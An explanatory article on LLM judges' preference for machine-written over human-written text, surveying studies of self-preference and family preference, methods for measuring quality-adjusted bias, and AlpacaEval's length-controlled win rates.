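# Reducing the preference for machine-written text in automated evaluation

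## What machine-text preference is and how it enters an evaluation

In automated evaluation of text, a language model, usually called a judge, grades or compares written work in place of human raters or alongside them. Developers use judges to rank chatbots and summarizers, and search engine operators use them to label documents as relevant or irrelevant to a query. A judge costs far less than a human rater and can evaluate thousands of texts in a day.

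Judges also have biases, and many prefer the longer of two texts or the one that comes first. Machine-text preference is a judge's tendency to rate machine-written text above human-written text of equal quality, whichever model wrote it. This preference is difficult to identify because a judge may instead pick the machine text for being better, and only an outside measure of quality can distinguish the two cases.

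### How an automated evaluation works

Most evaluations of this kind follow the same steps.

1. The person running the evaluation assembles a set of prompts, such as questions to answer or articles to summarize.
2. Each system under test, and sometimes a human writer, supplies a candidate text for each prompt.
3. The judge receives the prompt, the candidate text or texts and an instruction. In a pairwise comparison it sees two texts and picks the better one. In pointwise scoring it sees a single text and gives it a grade.
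4. A script extracts the verdict from the judge's reply. Careful evaluations run each pair twice, with the texts in opposite order.
5. The verdicts add up to an average grade or a win rate, which is the share of pairwise comparisons that a system's texts win against a baseline. A ranking, a shortlist or an acceptance decision follows.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a typical evaluation in *Blind to the Human Touch*. They showed each judge an article and two summaries, labelled "summary_1" and "summary_2", and required it to reply with only the label of the better one. If a judge changed its choice when they swapped the order of the summaries, they counted a tie.

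Machine-text preference acts at the third step and carries through the later ones. If a system writes as well as the human baseline, but the judge picks the machine text in 70% of pairs of equal quality, the system's win rate will be 70% instead of 50%. Adding more prompts will not fix this, because the error consistently favors the machine text. If the baseline is also machine-written, the preference mostly cancels because it benefits both texts. A judge can therefore seem reliable when ranking chatbots against each other but still misjudge comparisons with human text.

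A judge's tendency to choose whichever text comes first can hide its preference for machine text. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, give the arithmetic for a judge that chooses the first text in 80% of comparisons and, in the other 20%, chooses the machine text nine times in ten. Averaged over both orders, it chooses the machine text only 58% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9).

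Human and machine texts appear together in many settings. Benchmarks for summarization and translation have traditionally included human-written reference outputs, as *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes, so a judge that compares a system's output with a reference is comparing machine text with human text. A set of student essays may contain both kinds, and so may a set of job applications, which Xu, Li and Jiang study using résumés in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*. Search engines and question-answering systems also retrieve both kinds of documents. In peer review, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) estimated in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* that 3.3% of papers and 26.7% of reviews contained a substantial amount of machine text at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in the latest year of their data.

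### Machine-text preference, self-preference and family preference

Two narrower biases are easy to confuse with machine-text preference. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote, and family preference is its tendency to favour text from models that share its developer or lineage.

Suppose developer A makes models A1 and A2, and developer B makes B1. A1 judges a text by each model against a human text of equal quality. The table gives invented rates at which A1 picks the machine text.

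| Bias of the judge A1 | Text by A1 | Text by A2 | Text by B1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Machine-text preference only | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Self-preference only | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Family preference only | 70% | 70% | 50% |

The column for A1's own text shows 70% under all three biases, so comparing a judge's own output with human text cannot distinguish them. The remedies still differ. Replacing A1 with a judge from a third developer returns the rows for self-preference and family preference to 50%, because neither the new judge nor its relatives wrote any of the texts. The row for machine-text preference stays at 70% if the new judge shares that preference. Subtracting 20 points from every machine text's rate corrects that row, but under pure self-preference it wrongly lowers the rates for A2's and B1's texts to 30%.

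Laurito and colleagues collected the data for a real table of this kind. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) wrote descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and the same five models then chose between each machine description and an existing human one. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, later split the results with the formula

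y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i = j] + e_ij

Here y_ij is the share of comparisons in which judge j picked the text by model i over the human text, and μ is the overall level. The term a_i is the appeal of model i's text to all judges, b_j is judge j's general preference for machine text, and e_ij is noise. The term γ applies only when the judge and writer are the same model, so it measures self-preference.

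Across the three datasets, the estimated self-preference γ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The experiment had a 97% chance of detecting a true self-preference of five points. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did, so nearly all of the preference in this experiment was shared by the judges. The evidence on family preference is much weaker, because only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share a developer. They showed no extra preference for each other's text, but other studies in Żatuchin's survey found family effects of 3 to 12 points. Żatuchin discloses a commercial interest in a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but anyone can recompute the figures from public counts. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

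### Candidate causes and what each predicts

Several causes could produce machine-text preference, and more than one may be at work in the same judge.

Familiar wording is the most general of them. Its usual measure is perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}))

where N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and p is the probability that the judge assigns to each token given the ones before it. Predictable text has low perplexity. Language models write by choosing likely tokens, and models with similar training data tend to find the same tokens likely, so machine text should look familiar to most judges. In the experiments of *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), all but one or two of the judges gave higher ratings to responses with lower perplexity, whether or not they had written them. Those responses all came from models.

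Familiarity does not fully explain the preference, however. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sorted the outputs of twelve models by perplexity and still found self-preference in the most predictable quarter. It was clear on a coding benchmark (a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no self-preference) and barely visible on a medical one (1.03). *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compared answers in different languages, found a correlation of only −0.3 to −0.4 between the judge's preference and the difference in perplexity. To the extent that familiar wording causes the preference, rewording the texts should reduce it, and switching judges should have little effect.

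Length and formatting are easier to control. Without a word limit, the models in Laurito and colleagues' experiment wrote abstracts two to three times as long as the human ones. Chatbots also often use headings, bullet points and bold type. A preference caused by these features should disappear when both texts have the same length and plain formatting. Length alone cannot explain the findings, because the preference remained when Fang and colleagues kept their summaries near 100 words.

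A judge might also recognise its own writing and favour it. This idea draws on experiments in which models had to pick out their own output. On the coding benchmark just mentioned, the ratio rose to 1.88 for outputs that the judge identified as its own. If this were the cause, a judge would favour only its own text, and changing the judge would remove that text's advantage. This doesn't fit well with the preference that Laurito's five models shared.

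A judge may prefer a text for its claims rather than its style, if those claims match the judge's own answer. Żatuchin also reanalysed a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which models answered questions from two passages, one retrieved and one written by a model. A model's own passage had an advantage of 14.8 points. But a passage that a model writes from memory repeats claims the model would make anyway, so the experiment cannot distinguish a preference for the model's own text from a preference for text that matches the model's answer. If agreement is the cause, paraphrase will not help, because it keeps the same claims. Giving the judge a verified answer might help, and comparing only texts that state the same facts should too.

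Finally, the machine text may be better. In that case, human raters should pick it about as often as the judge does, and removing the judge's preference for it will make the evaluation less accurate. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) similarly argues that measured self-preference, the difference between a judge's scores for its own responses and for other models' responses, reflects both bias and quality. It proposes comparing the judge's scores with trusted "gold" judgments.

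### Evidence for the preference

As a check on quality, Laurito and colleagues asked research assistants to choose between the same descriptions without knowing who had written them. They counted as bias only the amount by which the models chose the machine-written version more often than the humans did. Each group chose the machine-written version at the following rates.

| Dataset | GPT-4 text: models | GPT-4 text: humans | GPT-3.5 text: models | GPT-3.5 text: humans |
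|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Film summaries | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

In a matched pair, a human text and a machine text have the same content in different words. The product descriptions come close to this because the models wrote from features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description. The gap is also widest for these descriptions, which suggests that the preference is for wording rather than content. The film summaries are a looser comparison, since the models received only a title and a year. The human results in the table are weak evidence because they come from 13 assistants, six for each dataset, and Laurito and colleagues call that test preliminary. They also do not determine the cause.

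A simulation of peer review gives similar evidence from much longer texts. *LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) took 100 human papers submitted to ICLR and had a research agent write a rival paper from the keywords of each. The agent searched the literature, chose an idea, designed experiments and wrote the paper in the conference's template. It predicted the experiments' results instead of running them. A review agent then simulated the review process, with three reviewers, a rebuttal, revised reviews and a meta-review, and accepted papers with an average score of at least 6 out of 10. On a separate set of real submissions, its decisions matched the conference's in 73.7% of cases.

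The machine papers won 66% of the head-to-head comparisons and the human papers won 26%, with the rest tied. Acceptance rates were 78% for machine papers and 49% for human papers. Li and colleagues had human annotators judge the 15 pairs with the largest gap in the machine's favour. The annotators preferred the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the machine paper in 33.3%. The judge therefore made errors on these pairs, but the sample is too small and extreme to establish its overall error rate.

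When Li and colleagues had a model polish the human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 at 40% polishing, which is direct evidence that wording is a cause of the preference. The machine papers were shorter, contrary to the usual expectation that judges favor longer text. The judges also gave low scores to human papers on critical subjects such as bias, risk and adversarial attacks. Every machine paper had passed after two rounds of revision, while 5% of the human papers still had not passed after five. If those papers score low because of their content, rewording would probably not help them pass.

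Fang and colleagues collected the largest set of verdicts, over 94,000, from nine judges with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters. The judges chose between human and machine summaries of news and how-to articles, and each machine summary was scored by how many words and short phrases it shared with the human one. For every judge except the smallest, the preference for the machine summary grew as the overlap fell. When the overlap score was above 0.5 out of 1, one judge, a Mistral model, picked the machine summary less than a quarter of the time. The study has no human ratings of the pairs, so some of the machine summaries may have been better. It also doesn't fully separate the effect of wording from that of content choice, because many of the high-overlap summaries were paraphrases of the human one.

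### Evidence against a general preference

Sharma and colleagues show how reviewers can appear to prefer machine-written text when they do not. They analysed over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three conferences and estimated from word frequencies which texts had help from a language model. At ICLR, reviewers who used a model seemed to be 0.38 points kinder to model-assisted papers than to other papers. The difference fell to 0.10 points when comparing reviews of the same paper, and it was no longer significant within groups of papers of similar quality. It arose because model-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers, whether or not a model helped write them, and model-assisted papers are more common among the weak ones.

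This is a strong reason for any study to control for quality, but it does not refute the findings of the simulated peer review. Leniency can raise a weak paper to the level of a good one, but it does not explain why the machine papers won two thirds of the comparisons. Sharma's study also counted a paper as model-assisted if an estimated 15% or more of its text was machine-written, and a human reviewer made the final decision on most of the scores.

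In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), AI judges that did not know who had written two pieces of literary prose chose the AI-written one 49.5% of the time, about the same as chance. This rules out a preference for machine-written text only if the human and AI texts were equally good.

The clearest study to find no preference for machine text comes from search. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) sampled 4,000 pairs of a query and a human-written passage, had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite every passage, and asked the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro to grade the relevance of both versions on a four-point scale. The rewritten passages did not receive higher grades, and received slightly more low ones, even though both models belong to the Gemini family. Putting the rewritten passages into a ranked list did not significantly change the list's score either. Rewriting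 may have dropped some details, which could mask a small preference.

The same judge did favour rankings produced by language models. On one set of queries, an ideal ordering built from human judgments scored 0.892 out of 1 under human labels, and the best model-based ranker scored 0.747. Under Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, the scores were 0.864 and 0.947. The passages in both rankings were human-written, so the preference seems to come from the judge and the ranker agreeing about what counts as relevant, and rewording the passages would not remove it. The judge may have shown no preference for rewritten text because of the task. A relevance grade depends on whether a passage answers the query, while Laurito's judges had to choose between two descriptions of the same product, with little besides the wording to decide on.

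## Measuring the preference before correcting it

The preference for machine-written text varies with the judge and the task, so anyone correcting it should first measure it on the kind of text they evaluate. A correction taken from another task could be too large, or could penalize machine text that the judge never favoured. Measuring again after the correction shows whether it worked.

### Collecting the verdicts

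The measurement needs matched pairs, the judge's verdict on each pair and an independent human verdict.

1. Build matched pairs. Collect human texts of the kind the judge will grade, ideally from before chatbots came into wide use, and have a model write a counterpart to each. Use several models, including some from developers other than the judge's, to separate machine-text preference from self-preference.
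2. Hold length and facts fixed. Give the model the facts from the human text and a word limit close to that text's own length. Drop any pair in which one text contains a fact that the other lacks.
3. Run the judge on each pair in both orders. If its choice changes with the order, count half a pick for each text. Showing each pair once in random order is cheaper and gives the same average, but it does not reveal how many verdicts depend on position.
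4. Collect blind human choices. Raters should see exactly what the judge sees, in random order and without labels, and answer the same question. Several raters should see each pair, so that their agreement can be reported.
5. Compute the raw gap and the quality-adjusted gap, each with a confidence interval.

Raters should also be able to call a tie. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, argue that forcing a choice between texts of nearly equal quality adds noise, and they had experts sort responses into groups of equal quality instead. Because raters found the texts in a tied pair equally good, the judge's raw gap on those pairs is a direct estimate of its machine-text preference.

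### The raw gap and the quality-adjusted gap

The raw gap compares how often the judge picks each kind of text:

raw gap = P(judge picks machine) − P(judge picks human)

The quality-adjusted gap uses the human choices to allow for machine texts that really are better:

quality-adjusted gap = P(judge picks machine | humans prefer machine) − P(judge picks human | humans prefer human)

Each term is the judge's accuracy on one kind of pair. If the judge makes mistakes equally often in both directions, the gap is zero. Xu and colleagues adapted the two measures from research on algorithmic fairness, where they are called statistical parity and equal opportunity.

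Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs with no ties, and the verdicts come out as follows.

| | Judge picks machine | Judge picks human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans prefer machine | 99 | 11 | 110 |
| Humans prefer human | 51 | 39 | 90 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The judge prefers the machine text in 150 of 200 pairs and the human text in 50, a raw gap of 50 percentage points. It agrees with the human raters in 99 of the 110 pairs (90%) where they prefer the machine text, but in only 39 of the 90 (43%) where they prefer the human text. The quality-adjusted gap is the difference between these two agreement rates, about 47 points.

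If the accuracies are a on n₁ pairs and b on n₂ pairs, the standard error of the quality-adjusted gap is √(a(1−a)/n₁ + b(1−b)/n₂). In the example, the 95% interval is 35 to 58 points for the quality-adjusted gap and 38 to 62 for the raw gap. If humans prefer each kind of text equally often, the margin of error is at most about 2/√n for n pairs in total, so 400 pairs are enough for a margin of 10 points. These formulas assume that the pairs are independent. When one human text appears in several pairs, a bootstrap that resamples human texts and keeps each text's pairs together gives a more accurate interval.

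The two gaps are close in this example because the humans were almost evenly split. If q is the share of pairs in which humans prefer the machine text, then

raw gap = quality-adjusted gap + (2q − 1)(a + b − 1)

The last term is the part of the raw gap that comes from quality. It is only 3 points here, but it can be much larger. If the machine text is better in 75% of pairs and the judge is right 80% of the time whichever text is better, the raw gap is 30 points and the quality-adjusted gap is zero.

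The adjustment works only if the human choices are reliable. If the raters in that last case had flipped coins, their choices would be unrelated to the judge's, and the quality-adjusted gap would also be 30 points. Careless raters therefore leave the effect of quality in the result, and adding more pairs does not remove it.

### The résumé study

Xu and colleagues started with 2,484 anonymized résumés from LiveCareer, a résumé-building site, all written before language models came into wide use. After removing those without a usable summary, they had 2,245 résumés from 24 occupational categories. They changed only the executive summary, the short passage in which candidates describe themselves.

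The experiment used nine models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral 7B and three Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. Each model received every résumé without its summary and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words, roughly the range of lengths in the middle half of the human summaries. Each model then compared its own summaries with the human ones. For each pair, it received only the two summaries, in random order, and replied with a single letter indicating which candidate's résumé it judged stronger.

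Eight of the nine models, all except the smallest Llama model, had raw gaps of 26 to 98 points in favour of their own summaries. A judge with a 26-point gap picked its own text in 63% of pairs, and one with a 98-point gap picked it in 99%.

To adjust for quality, the study used a conditional logistic regression, which compares the two texts within each pair. For a machine text and a human text it amounts to

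log[P(pick machine) / P(pick human)] = β₁ + β₂·Δφ + β₃·Δψ

Here Δφ is the difference between the two texts in a set of linguistic features, such as word count, long words, pronouns and emotional tone. Δψ is the difference in how closely each summary matches the rest of the résumé. The coefficient β₁ is the advantage that remains for the machine text when both differences are zero, and it converts to a gap of (e^β₁ − 1)/(e^β₁ + 1). For GPT-4o, β₁ was 2.305, which gives a gap of 82 percentage points.

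Xu and colleagues also ran a second version, in which they had the models polish the human summary, with instructions to keep every fact and roughly the same length. The table converts the coefficients from both versions into adjusted gaps, in points.

| Judge | New summary written from the résumé | Polished human summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78 | 47 |
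| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68 | 54 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67 | 63 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1 | −6 |

The second column better measures a preference for wording, because the new summaries often contained more information than the human ones. In one published example, the human summary asks for a customer service job and describes the writer as friendly and analytical. GPT-4o's version lists the candidate's languages, previous jobs and degree, so a judge looking for the stronger candidate has a good reason to pick it. The gap for GPT-4o and Qwen fell by about 40% when the facts stayed the same, but the gap remained large for all the bigger models.

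The study also simulated how the preference would affect hiring. It entered five people twice each, once with a human-written summary and once with a summary the judge wrote, and the judge shortlisted four of the ten entries. A judge with no preference would choose two of each kind on average. Across occupations, the entries with the judge's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantage in sales and accounting. Xu and colleagues also tested two remedies, a changed prompt and a vote among three judges.

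#### Comparisons between models

The preference was much weaker and less consistent when three of the judges compared their own summaries with those of other models. Positive numbers mean that the judge preferred its own text.

| Judge | Other text by | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 15.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | 28 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | 45 | 5 (not significant) |
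| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −39 | −18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | 1.6 | −3 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 | −6.7 | 2 (not significant) |

These comparisons suggest that most of the gap against human text is a general preference for machine text, although Xu and colleagues describe their results as self-preference. The same three judges had adjusted gaps of 72 to 82 points against human summaries and at most 15.5 points against another model's. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. The study cannot confirm this interpretation, because no judge compared a human summary with one by a model other than itself.

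#### Limits of the study

The regression controls for style more than for quality. Pronouns and emotional tone are weak signs of how well a summary presents a candidate, so some real differences in quality probably remain in β₁. Controlling for style can also remove part of the preference that the study set out to measure, if a judge favours machine text because of its long words or confident tone. For the most one-sided judges, the adjusted gaps are also extrapolations. With a raw gap of 98 points, the human summary wins only about 22 of the 2,245 pairs, which is very little data for estimating the gap between texts with the same features.

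The study's human ratings are a more direct check, but there are few of them. Xu and colleagues recruited 18 annotators through the recruitment site Prolific and assigned three to each of six comparisons. Each annotator judged 30 pairs without knowing the sources, for a total of 90 judgements per comparison. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B all tended to choose their own summaries even when the annotators preferred the human-written one. In the comparisons between models, none of the gaps based on human ratings was significant. For Llama against GPT-4o, the estimate was 12.9 points, with a 95% interval from −21.9 to 47.3, so the sample was too small to detect a moderate preference.

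The annotators and the judge also had different tasks. The annotators could open the full résumé and chose the summary that represented it better, while the judge saw no résumé and chose the stronger candidate. This may explain some of their disagreement. Length was also only partly controlled, since the word limit applied to the machine summaries but not to the human ones, which ran from 3 to 1,216 words.

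### Judge errors on hard pairs

Even a large quality-adjusted gap can come from ordinary mistakes if one kind of pair is harder than the other. In the worked example, the judge agreed with the humans in 39 of the 90 pairs where they preferred the human text. Guessing would have produced about 45 agreements, and the difference is within the margin of error. If the human texts were only slightly better in those pairs, while the machine texts were clearly better in the others, a judge with no preference for machine text could be right on 50% of the hard pairs and 90% of the easy ones, a quality-adjusted gap of 40 points.

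Studies of self-preference often look at questions that the judge answered badly and count how often it still votes for its own answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) objects that a model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to recognize the right solution, and may then vote for a wrong answer regardless of who wrote it.

Their control replaces the judge's answer with another model's. They first record the probability that the judge votes for its own inferior answer over a better reference answer. They then find other models that also lost to the same reference on the same question, and record the probability that the judge votes for those answers. The difference is the estimate of self-preference:

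Δ = P(votes for own inferior answer) − P(votes for another model's inferior answer)

Each difference compares answers to a single question, so the question's difficulty cancels out. A paired t-test then checks whether the average difference is above zero. Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs. The judges' general errors accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference the original method had measured. The preference vanished or became negative in 44% of the experiments, and in half of the experiments the result was no longer statistically significant.

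The average hides large differences between judges, as these examples show.

| Judge | Task | Votes for own inferior answer | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | MATH-500 (mathematics) | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
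| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The 89.6% figure makes the remaining preference look smaller than it is. A judge that guesses will pick its own wrong answer half the time, so the original measure starts far above zero for any fallible judge. A remaining difference of 20 points could still change a ranking. Some estimates are also imprecise, and the one for Qwen on MATH-500 is based on only 20 questions.

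The control answer might be better or worse than the judge's answer, since both only had to lose to the reference. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only control answers that made the same mistake as the judge, and got consistent but noisier results. For the open-ended tasks, other language models decided which answer was better, so any bias in their verdicts also affects the results.

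The control answers all came from models, so a general preference for machine text cancels out, and the results are not evidence for or against it. Adapting the method to test for this preference would require a good human text and two weaker texts of similar quality, one written by a human and one by a machine. If the judge picks the weak machine text over the good text more often than it picks the weak human text over the good text, difficulty cannot explain the difference.

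### Regression on human scores

When the judge gives grades instead of choosing between texts, a regression can separate its biases from quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use the formula

S̃ = α + δ_j + β_j·S + γ_j·[j wrote the text] + λ_F·[another model in j's family wrote it] + η_d + ε

S̃ is the score from judge j, and S is the average human score for the same text. The term δ_j is the judge's general leniency, and β_j describes how strongly its scores follow the human ones. The term γ_j is self-preference, and λ_F is family preference. Finally, α is a constant, η_d adjusts for the quality being rated (such as helpfulness), and ε is noise.

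In the paper's illustration, β_j is 0.8, γ_j is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If humans score two texts at 0.5, the judge gives 0.4 to the other model's text and 0.65 to its own. Subtracting human scores from the judge's scores would confuse the judge's bias toward its own text with leniency, because a lenient judge gives everyone high scores. Comparing the judge's scores without using human scores would confuse that bias with a difference in quality.

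Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected 5,364 answers from nine models to 596 prompts. Three trained raters scored each answer on six qualities, and the same nine models served as judges. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings justified. The older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers more harshly. Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models in their families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

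These effects were small in absolute terms, but most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and a difference of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about as large as the bias. A small bias can therefore determine which of two strong models ranks higher. Controlling for length barely changed the estimates. The judges gave longer answers higher scores, but this link almost disappeared once the regression included the human scores.

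If the human scores are noisy, the regression underestimates the effect of quality, and a judge that writes better answers may appear to favour itself. Agreement between the raters was modest, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but most scores were high, so raters could easily agree by chance. The regression also assumes that humans and judges share any other biases. If a judge likes a certain style more than humans do, and also writes in that style, the regression will count the difference as self-preference.

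All the texts in this study were machine-written. Spiliopoulou and colleagues note that the method can measure other biases, as long as the data include a group of texts that the bias does not affect. For machine-text preference, that group would be human-written texts. A single regression could estimate machine-text preference, self-preference and family preference separately if the data included these texts and the model included a term μ_j·[a model wrote the text].

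### What a sound baseline needs

The measure of quality must not share the bias under test, which rules out using other language models to score quality, a shortcut that works reasonably well for self-preference. Yang and colleagues had two outside models, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score the answers of 20 models to 100 prompts, and treated two answers as equal if their scores differed by no more than 0.25 points out of 10. The scoring cost $77.81, while they estimated that human ratings would cost $5,000 to $7,500. On pairs chosen to be difficult, the scoring matched the experts' groups 79.8% of the time.

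Using a model's scores to match machine and human texts for quality would hide a judge's preference for machine text if the scoring model shares it. Suppose the scoring model adds one point to every machine text. A machine text worth 7 and a human text worth 8 will then both receive an 8 and count as equal. A judge with the same preference will pick each about half the time and appear neutral. Comparisons with human text therefore need human ratings, or tasks with answers that can be checked.

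A baseline should also show that the judge can tell good texts from bad ones. Yang and colleagues gave each judge 100 pairs of texts whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points and required it to pick the better text in 80% of them. Without this test, a judge that answers at random can look fair. Llama 3.2 3B had a measured self-preference of −0.001, but it chose its own answer in both presentation orders for only 0.7% of pairs. The rate for other models' answers was equally low, so its verdicts depended almost entirely on position.

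Finally, the baseline has to account for how much judges in general like a writer's text. Yang and colleagues try to do this by subtracting the rate at which the judge consistently picks a designated text when two other models wrote the pair. Because their definition counts each pair twice, once with each text as the designated one, this rate is always half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever styles it likes. Subtracting it corrects for indecision but leaves in any advantage that comes from style. Their estimates range from 0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and part of that range may reflect how much judges in general like each model's writing.

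The control in Roytburg and colleagues has a similar weakness, since a large model's wrong answers may be more convincing to every judge. The regression in Spiliopoulou and colleagues does too, because it has no term for the writer's general appeal. Having several judges rate the same texts from several writers solves the problem by allowing a separate estimate for each writer, as in Żatuchin's formula. For machine-text preference, the set of writers should include several humans, so that one person's unusually good or bad writing doesn't determine the result.

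## Length-controlled win rates

Length is easier to test than other causes of a judge's preference because a script can count characters. A length-controlled win rate estimates how often a system would win if its texts were as long as the baseline's.

The method comes from AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark of 805 instructions released in 2023. For each instruction, the system being tested and a baseline model (GPT-4 Turbo) both write a response. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the system's response is better, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. AlpacaEval's designers randomized the order of the responses but did not control for length, because people in their data also tended to prefer longer responses. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, it turned out that developers could raise a model's score substantially by making it more verbose.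 In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) proposed a correction that needs no new verdicts.

### The regression

The correction is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three terms:

P(m wins) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ·tanh(Δlen/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)·γ_x]

Here m is the system under test, b is the baseline, x is the instruction, and logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability.

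- The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the system's advantage over the baseline after the other two terms have explained what they can.
- In the length term, Δlen is the length of the system's response minus that of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of this difference. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so each extra paragraph matters less than the one before.
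- The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x, and ψ_m − ψ_b is how much that difficulty affects the system's chances. Including it makes the other estimates more precise.

Dubois and colleagues first fit all the systems on the leaderboard together to estimate γ_x for each instruction. They then keep those values and fit the remaining coefficients for one system at a time, so adding a new system leaves the older scores unchanged. Finally, they set the length term to zero and average over the instructions:

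length-controlled win rate = 100 · average over x of logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)·γ_x]

Suppose the model term is 0.2, φ is 0.8 and the instruction term is zero. The table gives the predicted win probability at three length differences, measured in units of s.

| Length difference | Length term | Win probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 73% |

A system that wins 69% of the time with responses one unit longer than the baseline's has a length-controlled win rate of 55%. A second unit of length would raise the raw win rate by only about 3 points. The length-controlled rate still behaves like a win rate, in that a system scores 50% against itself, and swapping the system and the baseline turns 55% into 45%.

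### Results on AlpacaEval

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked six models to answer either in as much detail as possible or as concisely as possible. These are the win rates for five of them.

| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: verbose | Controlled: concise | Controlled: verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
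| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 22.0 |

The correction shrank the range for GPT-4 Turbo from 41 points to 10 and almost eliminated Mixtral's, but it did much less for the other three models. GPT-4's range fell from 13.8 to 12.2 points, and GPT-3.5's grew slightly. Dubois and colleagues report that the normalized standard deviation across prompts fell from 25% to 10%, but some of that improvement comes from higher scores, which make the same range smaller in relative terms. Some of the remaining difference may reflect a real difference in quality, because a model told to be concise can leave out useful content. We can't tell how much from this experiment without human ratings of the two versions.

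Their second test compared the scores with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. Across 38 models, controlling for length raised the rank correlation with the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, the highest of any automatic benchmark that Dubois and colleagues knew of. The improvement fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07). Arena visitors may also be swayed by length and style, so agreement with them does not prove that a score is free of bias.

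The correction changed the leaderboard considerably. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose responses averaged 1,140 characters, rose 20 places. A Mistral model tuned with a reward model, whose responses averaged 2,616 characters, fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues think some open models had been exploiting the judge's preference for length.

### Truncated outputs and alternative corrections

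A developer can also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The cut responses lost and the full ones won, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that the system would do very well at equal length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%.

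Their defence is regularization, which penalizes large values of φ so that the regression explains poor results through the model term first. This lowered the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate, and had no noticeable effect on ordinary systems.

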